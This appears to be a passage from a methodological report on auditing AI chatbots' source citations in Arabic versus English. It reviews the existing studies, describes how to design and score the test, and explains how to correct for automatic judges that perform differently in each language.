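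The questions were multiple choice, with five options. On average, the models correctly answered 89% of the Arabic questions, 91% of those from the English service for the US and Canada, and 79% of the Hindi questions. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 scored about one point higher in Arabic than in English, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about five points lower. The questions differed between services, so the small gaps between Arabic and English may not be due to language.

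The models may also be weaker in Arabic than their multiple-choice scores suggest. On a separate day, the team removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers. GPT-5's score fell by about 15 points across all languages but by 32 points in Arabic. The Arabic drop amounts to eight answers out of 25, which is too few to establish a gap but enough to justify further testing.

English Wikipedia was among the three most-cited domains for Arabic questions. Citations were spread over so many sites that even a top-ranked domain can have a small share, so this ranking does not by itself show a strong preference for English. For Hindi questions, for example, English Wikipedia ranked first with only 3.1% of the citations. Arabic news sites also appeared often for Arabic questions. GPT-4o mini mostly cited Al Jazeera, the Arabic service of the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the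 Egyptian newspapers *Al-Masry Al-Youm* and *Youm7*.

The domain counts are incomplete because the two Gemini models often returned redirect links that hid the final address. The team also sent all its questions from servers in the United States, through developer interfaces rather than the apps most people use, so an Arabic speaker using an app in Amman might see different sources.

Across the six models, the correlation between how often a model cited sources and how accurate it was was weak and not statistically significant. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers and got 85% of the questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited a source in 85% of its answers and got 94% right.

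| Study | Answers | Languages | Arabic included | Support checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1,140 | 7 | No | No |
| EBU | 2,709 | 14 | No | Yes, by journalists |
| Suzgun and colleagues | 12,600 | 6 | Yes | No |

Neither researchers nor news organizations appear to have published an audit of whether the sources in consumer products' Arabic answers support their claims. Results for other languages are a poor substitute, because a product can fail in one large language and not in another, as ChatGPT's difficulties in Japanese and Google's in Hindi show.

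### Whether an English page is a fault in an Arabic answer

An English page may be the best evidence for an Arabic answer. Much medical research appears only in English, so a product that cited only Arabic pages might cite a commercial health site instead of a clinical trial, or find no source. If the person who asked can't read English, a doctor, journalist or relative who can may be able to check the citation for them. Arabic pages can also be hard to check, since a specialist article may be too technical or behind a paywall.

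The argument for citing an Arabic page is that a citation should let the reader verify the claim. The toolkit for developers that the EBU published with its study counts sources that readers can't easily access for verification as a sourcing error. The EBU's report gives paywalls as an example, and notes that a paywalled page may still be an accurate and appropriate source. Similarly, an English page may be accurate and appropriate but hard to verify for someone who reads only Arabic, as the parent in the migraine example might.

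English sources can also differ on the facts. BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English maritime sources gave 10% to 12%. Models that found the English sources answered with the English figure. The sources supported that answer, but it was wrong for a question about the Hindi report. Suzgun and colleagues found that this kind of substitution was common among the Hindi errors. It could also affect Arabic questions about local events, where an English summary may be older or less detailed than the original report.

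The best language for a source depends on the claim and on what has been published. For the effect of a drug, an English trial is often the best source, even for an Arabic reader. For a new rule in Jordan, an Arabic source will usually be closer to the facts and easier for that reader to check. When an Arabic page supports the claim equally well, citing only the English one makes the answer harder to check for no benefit.

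When only an English source is suitable, the product can say that the page is in English and show the relevant sentence with an Arabic translation. This would help the parent notice the word "adult", if the translation kept it. The reader would still have to trust the translation, so the product also needs to link to the original for anyone who can read it. A product could also cite an English study together with an Arabic page that explains it, but only if the Arabic page supports the same claim. Nguyen and colleagues note the risk of relying on machine-translated Western pages that ignore local medical practice.

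## How to test citations in Arabic against citations in English

An evaluator could run the missing audit of Arabic answers with a few hundred questions and a small team that reads both languages well. Making the Arabic and English results comparable is the hard part, because many steps in the test can produce a gap between them that the AI system did not cause.

### Writing the questions

Every question needs an Arabic and an English version with exactly the same meaning. Bilingual writers should draft half the questions in Arabic and half in English before translating them, so that the test reflects what speakers of both languages want to know. A second person then compares the two versions. In the XOR-AttriQA study by Muller and colleagues, one odd word in a translated question may have changed the raters' verdict.

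Half of the questions should be about subjects documented mainly in Arabic, such as a Jordanian labor rule, and the other half about subjects documented mainly in English, such as a drug trial. This guards against mistaking an effect of the subject for an effect of the language. In Alrajeh's test, the choice of law mattered far more than the language of the question. The team searches for sources in both languages before the test and records what it finds. A separate set of questions that no source answers shows whether the system reports that it found nothing.

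The Arabic and English halves of the test also need the same mix of easy and hard questions. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) tested 18 models on questions that came with about 20 documents each. GPT-5.2 cited the right document almost every time when a single document held the answer, but when the answer depended on a chain of two to four documents, it cited only 87% of the documents it needed, even on questions it answered correctly. If questions with Arabic sources needed such chains more often, the system would seem worse at citing Arabic even if the language made no difference.

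The test has to vary the language of the documents separately from the language of the question. An evaluator who controls the document collection can keep only one randomly chosen language version of each document, as Amiraz and colleagues did. An evaluator testing a product that searches the live web can only record the language of each cited page and compare the two halves of the question set.

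The tester should send the Arabic and English versions of a question to the system on the same day, from the same country and in new sessions. Asking each version at least twice shows how much the answers vary when the language stays the same.

### Saving the pages as cited

A page that supports a claim today may no longer support it next month, so the evaluator should save each cited page's full text, a screenshot, the final URL and the time as soon as the answer appears.

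Programs that test links don't reliably detect whether a page is available. The link checker that Rao and colleagues built could not classify 10% to 20% of the links that models cited. When they tried 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were either live or accessible to people but closed to automated visitors. Some sites may also block visitors from abroad, so an evaluator in Europe should try a failed link to an Arab government site from within the region before counting it as dead.

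An Arabic page's absence from a web archive is weak evidence that the page never existed. *Who and What Links to the Internet Archive* (2013) found that English pages made up the largest share of successful requests to the Wayback Machine, and attributed this to good archive coverage of English-speaking countries. The finding is old, but an evaluator would need current figures before assuming coverage is now equal.

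### Splitting answers into claims

Most answers contain several claims, and a citation may support only some of them. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the errors in 4,000 Arabic answers by a small Arabic-focused model. One question was which chapter of the Qur'an has two places where readers prostrate themselves. The model's answer was "al-Hajj, verses 18 and 29". The chapter and the first verse are right, but the second verse should be 77. An evaluator who splits the answer into three claims records two correct claims and one error.

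Splitting also makes long and short answers comparable. In the same data, 20% of answers with up to five words contained an error, compared with 59% of answers with 16 to 30 words. So a system that wrote longer answers in English would look worse in English if the evaluator only counted how many answers had at least one error.

The team should split each answer into claims in its original language, before anyone translates it, and keep qualifiers such as "in adults" with the claims they limit. The same people should split the Arabic and English answers, because separate groups might split one language more finely and so count more claims in it.

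### Scoring each condition on its own

| Check | What the checker decides | Who or what can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether the source exists | Databases, then a person |
| Identity | Whether the title, author, date and number belong to it | Databases, then a person |
| Access | Whether the page opens and the user can read its language | A browser, then a person |
| Support | Whether the source contains the claim | A person who reads both languages |
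| Quotation | Whether the wording matches, or a translation keeps the meaning | A program for same-language quotations, a bilingual person for translated ones |
| Missing citations | Whether a claim that needs a source lacks one | A person |

One combined score would not show which condition fails. A system could cite real but irrelevant pages in Arabic and relevant but dead ones in English, and get the same score in both languages. The evaluator also needs to report supported claims as a share of all claims that need a source. Otherwise, a system that cites only its safest claims in Arabic would look better in Arabic.

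Recording separately whether each answer is correct keeps wrong answers from lowering the citation score. Buchmann and Gurevych count a citation failure only when the answer is right but the cited documents do not fully support it. In their example, the user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", the answer is wrong and no citation could fix it. A citation failure occurs if the model gives the right date but cites only the second document, which does not show that Kinshasa is the capital.

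Buchmann and Gurevych therefore score citations only on the questions that a model answered correctly. On one set of questions, this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 62.5% to 76.1%. The model had answered 54% of those questions correctly, so its citation score on the others must have been about 46%. Suppose a model had these same two citation scores, 76.1% and 46%, in both languages, but answered 70% of the questions correctly in English and 50% in Arabic. Its overall citation scores would be 67% in English and 61% in Arabic, and the whole gap would come from answering fewer questions correctly in Arabic.

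Scoring citations only for correct answers can mean comparing different questions in Arabic and English, so the fairest comparison uses only the questions the system answered correctly in both languages. Scoring this way also excludes wrong answers that faithfully repeat a mistaken source, which is a reason to publish this score alongside the score for all answers.

### Finding out whether a reference exists

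Several free programs check academic references by looking up titles and authors in databases such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such programs in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, using 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had already checked the references by hand, confirming 71 and finding problems in the other 33, such as wrong titles, mismatched authors or identifiers that did not resolve.

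| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

False alarms matter most when few references are bad. Suppose a system gives 1,000 references and 20 have problems. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would flag 19 of the 20, along with about 497 good ones, so only one flag in 27 would be correct. Badalova and Mayr therefore recommend checking flagged references by hand.

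Arabic references are likely to cause even more false alarms. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, explains how that tool compares titles. It counts the fewest single-character changes that turn one title into the other, written lev(*a*, *b*), and divides by the length of the longer title:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = 1 − lev(*a*, *b*) / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

An Arabic title and its English translation share no letters, so their similarity is close to zero even when the reference is accurate.

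Names cause a subtler problem. The tool takes the authors' family names from the database and looks for them in the reference, but Arabic names have several accepted spellings in Latin letters. Sharif, Shareef and Cherif can all stand for شريف. Suppose that the database lists a paper's only author as Cherif and an answer calls the same person Sharif. The title matches perfectly and the author not at all, so the tool's confidence is

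100 − 0.5 × (100 − 0) = 50

and it then subtracts more points for the mismatch, although the reference is correct.

The same tool would probably also miss made-up author names written in Arabic script. It looks for capitalized words that match nothing in the database record, and Arabic script has no capital letters.

Studies also define an invented reference differently. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as invented when its title has no exact or canonical match in the databases, a rule that would wrongly flag many translated titles. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) includes a search for translated titles. *RefVerifier* (2026) separates references that nobody can validate, such as unpublished manuscripts, from suspicious ones whose details contradict the record. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counts a reference as invented only if repeated manual searches fail to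 find it and it contains demonstrably false details.

The last definition suits Arabic best, since a real book from a small publisher in Khartoum may not appear in any of the databases. Before calling a reference invented, an Arabic speaker should reconstruct the likely original title and search for it in library catalogs and, for laws, in the official gazette. If the search fails and no detail is provably false, the accurate label is "not found".

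A reference can identify the right work and still contain a mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the bibliographic details of 931 papers. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every detail. The evaluator should therefore give separate scores for whether a reader could identify the work and whether every detail is correct. Rao and Callison-Burch also accepted any published version of a paper, such as a preprint or a journal article. Likewise, if a journal prints an article's title in both Arabic and English, the evaluator should accept either title.

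### Digits, dates, vowels and dialect

Arabic has more than one correct way to write many details. ٢٩ and 29 are the same number, but a program that compares characters would reject a correct citation of Article 29 if the law used ٢٩. The names of Gregorian months also vary by country. January is يناير in Egypt and كانون الثاني in Lebanon.

The Islamic (Hijri) year is about 11 days shorter than the Gregorian year, so a Hijri year does not match a single Gregorian year. The year 1443 ran from August 2021 to July 2022, so a source dated only 1443 could be from 2021 or 2022. When a source gives a full date, the test should allow a difference of a day or so between the calendars, because some Hijri calendars depend on sightings of the moon. Bekhouche and colleagues told their experts to accept equivalent dates in the two calendars and different transliterations of a name.

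Programs should ignore short vowel marks when they search for a title or an ordinary quotation. They can also treat common spelling variants as equal, such as the letter alif with and without a hamza (أ and ا). Scripture needs a second, stricter comparison that treats wrong vowel marks as errors, as IslamicEval 2025 did.

Dialect should be tested separately. Laws and news stories are in formal Arabic, but many people type questions in the dialect they speak. If the Arabic questions mixed the two, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a weak result came from Arabic in general or from a dialect such as Moroccan Arabic. The main comparison should use formal Arabic, with the same questions in one or two dialects as an extra set. A rater who speaks the dialect should grade those answers.

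### Quotations translated from another language

When an Arabic answer quotes an English source, the evaluator should get the original English passage from the system or the saved page and have a bilingual rater judge the Arabic against it. If nobody can find a matching passage, the quotation fails, however natural it sounds. If the passage exists, the rater decides whether the translation keeps its meaning, changes a detail or changes the main point. The answer should also make clear that the quotation is a translation.

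Translating the Arabic back into English and comparing the result with the source may look like a cheaper check, but it can hide a serious error. Suppose that an English report says "The ministry sanctioned the company's exports", and the context shows that the ministry approved them. The Arabic answer reads:

فرضت الوزارة عقوبات على صادرات الشركة

The Arabic sentence means that the ministry imposed penalties on the exports, but the report says that it approved them. A translation program might well turn the Arabic back into "The ministry sanctioned the company's exports". The two English sentences would then match word for word, hiding the error, because "sanctioned" can mean either "approved" or "penalized".

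Back-translation can also reject an accurate quotation. "Physicians" may come back as "doctors", and "must not" as "may not". When the two English texts differ in meaning, the evaluator still doesn't know which translation went wrong. Back-translation can help evaluators pick out quotations for a closer look, but they should not count a match as a pass.

### A worked comparison of 200 questions

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator asks 200 questions in both languages. An answer counts as supported if every claim that needs a source has a citation that supports it.

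| Questions | Supported in both | English only | Arabic only | Neither | English total | Arabic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 documented mainly in English | 72 | 20 | 3 | 5 | 92% | 75% |
| 100 documented mainly in Arabic | 58 | 10 | 9 | 23 | 68% | 67% |
| All 200 | 130 | 30 | 12 | 28 | 80% | 71% |

The English answers are supported for 130 + 30 = 160 questions, or 80%, and the Arabic answers for 130 + 12 = 142, or 71%. To decide whether chance could explain the gap of 9 points, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results. It ignores the 158 questions with the same result in both languages. If language made no difference, the other 42 should split about evenly, with some 21 on each side. Here they split 30 to 12. With *b* and *c* for these two counts, the test statistic is

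(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324/42 ≈ 7.7

Values above 3.84 occur by chance only 5% of the time, and values above 7.7 less than 1% of the time. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 15 points. Treating the Arabic and English answers as unrelated groups would widen the interval to between 1 and 17 points, because it ignores the pairing.

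The first two rows show where the gap comes from. Among the questions documented mainly in English, 20 have support only in English and 3 only in Arabic, for a statistic of 12.6. Among those documented mainly in Arabic, the split is 10 to 9, for a statistic of 0.05. This system has trouble using English sources in Arabic answers. It has a separate problem with questions documented mainly in Arabic, where about a third of the answers lack support in either language. An evaluator who tested only questions documented mainly in English would have missed the second problem and measured a gap of 17 points.

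The results of this test are best analyzed by question rather than by claim. Several claims in one answer often depend on the same page, so treating them as independent evidence would make the result look more certain than it is.

### How an automatic judge can create a gap

If an automatic judge decides which citations count as supported, its own errors can look like a difference between the languages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that true support is 80% in both languages. The judge accepts 95% of supported citations in English but only 85% in Arabic. In both languages, it also wrongly accepts 10% of the unsupported ones. The judge then reports

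English: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.76 + 0.02 = 78%

Arabic: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.68 + 0.02 = 70%

The 8-point gap comes entirely from the judge. A larger test would be more misleading, because with enough questions even an artificial gap becomes statistically significant.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can undo their effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let *θ* be the true share of supported citations, *q*₁ the share of supported citations that the judge accepts, and *q*₀ the share of unsupported ones that it rejects. The judge's reported share *p* consists of correct and mistaken acceptances:

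*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ*, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also shows, gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In the example, *q*₀ is 0.90 in both languages, so

English: (0.78 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.68/0.85 = 80%

Arabic: (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.60/0.75 = 80%

The evaluator has to measure the judge's error rates separately in each language by comparing its verdicts with people's. Using the English rates for Arabic would give 0.60/0.85, or about 71%, which turns the false gap of 8 points into one of more than 9. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem in comparisons of two models. In a test with real exam questions, using one set of error rates for both models made the better model confidently appear to be the worse one. Fiedler did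 not compare languages, but the same mathematics applies whenever a judge's error rates differ between the two groups being compared.

Correction also costs precision. With *n* citations graded by the judge, and *m*₁ supported and *m*₀ unsupported citations that people have checked, the standard error is approximately the square root of

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

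Suppose people check 200 random Arabic citations and find 160 supported and 40 unsupported. That puts support at 80%, give or take 5.5 points. If the automatic judge then grades 2,000 other citations and the evaluator corrects the result for the judge's errors, the margin is about 7 points, which is wider than with the human verdicts alone. A judge that was right 98% of the time on both supported and unsupported citations would reduce the margin to about 3 points. For a test of 200 questions, it is usually better to have people check every citation.

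When there are too many citations for that, the evaluator can start from the human verdicts and use the automatic ones to make the estimate more precise. PPI++, a method of this kind, stayed reliable in Fiedler's simulations even when the automatic judge was poor. It needs human verdicts for both sides of the comparison, here Arabic and English.

### How well automatic judges work in Arabic

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Atif and colleagues had people grade a sample of 96 answers about Islamic law, half in Arabic and half in English. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

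| Agreement between | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o and people | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku and people | 0.73 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o agreed with the Arabic graders almost as well as they agreed with each other. Much of its drop in Arabic therefore probably reflects how hard the Arabic answers were to grade. Claude 3.5 Haiku was nearly as good as GPT-4o in English but far worse in Arabic, a gap that an evaluator who tested both judges only in English would have missed.

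Bhatia and colleagues compared their judge with people on 200 items, half in Arabic and half in English, and found 79% agreement. Agreement could still differ widely between the two languages, since 89% in English and 69% in Arabic would give the same average.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether five models gave the same verdict on the same text in different languages. Across 25 languages, the average Fleiss' kappa was only about 0.3. They name Arabic among the languages where verdicts matched the English ones poorly, although only their summarization data included it. The kappa values somewhat understate the judges' consistency because every text was a correct answer. When nearly all verdicts are the same, kappa can be low even if few of them differ. On one set of questions, GPT-4o correctly accepted 92% of the answers, but its kappa was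 0.37.

Simple agreement has the opposite weakness, as with the detectors tested on XOR-AttriQA. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that it can greatly overstate a judge's consistency when one label dominates. The two rates *q*₁ and *q*₀ avoid both problems and are also required for the correction.

Attempts to make judges more consistent have had limited success. Fu and Liu got better agreement across languages when the judge had to explain its verdict, and a majority vote of three open models was usually more consistent than the least consistent of the three. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports kappa values from about 0.19 to 0.55 on six datasets, and the methods it tested changed them little.

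AI judges do better in Arabic on simpler decisions. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three models judged whether an answer complied with or refused a request to write misinformation. They agreed with people more than 85% of the time in most languages, and agreement in Arabic was among the highest. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) reports a high correlation between automatic and human scores for cultural appropriateness in both Arabic and English. Its judge also gave nearly identical scores when the researchers repeated the grading three times, although consistent scores can still be wrong.

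Results for dialect are less settled. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) compared a judge's scores with people's scores for translations involving Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati Arabic. They mostly differed by less than one point on average, but the gap was larger for the model that translated worst. A judge with that pattern is least accurate on the weakest models, whose failures evaluators most need to measure.

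*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used automatic judges in multilingual work. Eight did not test the judge at all, and some others tested it only in English. One team translated an English benchmark into Arabic and relied on evidence that the judge worked in English.

Checking a citation across languages is harder than most of these tasks, because the judge has to compare a claim in one language with a long page in another. No published study appears to report how often a judge correctly decides whether an English page supports an Arabic claim, so evaluators have to measure this for the judge they use.

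### What people still have to check

Bilingual raters should check whether the cited document supports the claim for a random sample of citations in each combination of answer and document language. The sample should include both citations the judge accepted and citations it rejected. If raters reviewed only the rejections, they would find where the judge was too strict in Arabic but miss the unsupported citations it accepted. Reviewing accepted citations matters because automatic scores were much higher than human-based ones in the RAGTIME results of Lawrie and colleagues.

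People also have to check every translated quotation and every reference that the databases don't contain. A lawyer should review doubtful legal citations, and a scholar of Islam should review doubtful citations of scripture, because knowing both languages is not enough to tell whether an article of law or a hadith settles the question.

A test can follow Alansari and Luqman, who had two native speakers grade each Arabic answer independently and a third expert settle any disagreements. The raters should first decide only whether there is an error, and name its type afterward. In the study by Bekhouche and colleagues, experts and reviewers agreed very well on whether an answer contained an error (a kappa of 0.92) and less well on its type (0.80), such as whether a claim had the wrong citation or was attributed to the wrong source.

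Human raters can create a false gap too. Suppose sources support 80% of the claims in both languages, and raters misjudge 5% of English claims and 10% of Arabic claims, whether or not the source supports the claim. They will report support rates of 77% in English and 74% in Arabic. The same bilingual raters should grade both languages, with the Arabic and English answers in mixed order. The evaluator can also give them some claims twice, once in each language, with the same source. If a rater accepts the English version of a claim and rejects a faithful Arabic version, the difference comes from the grading.
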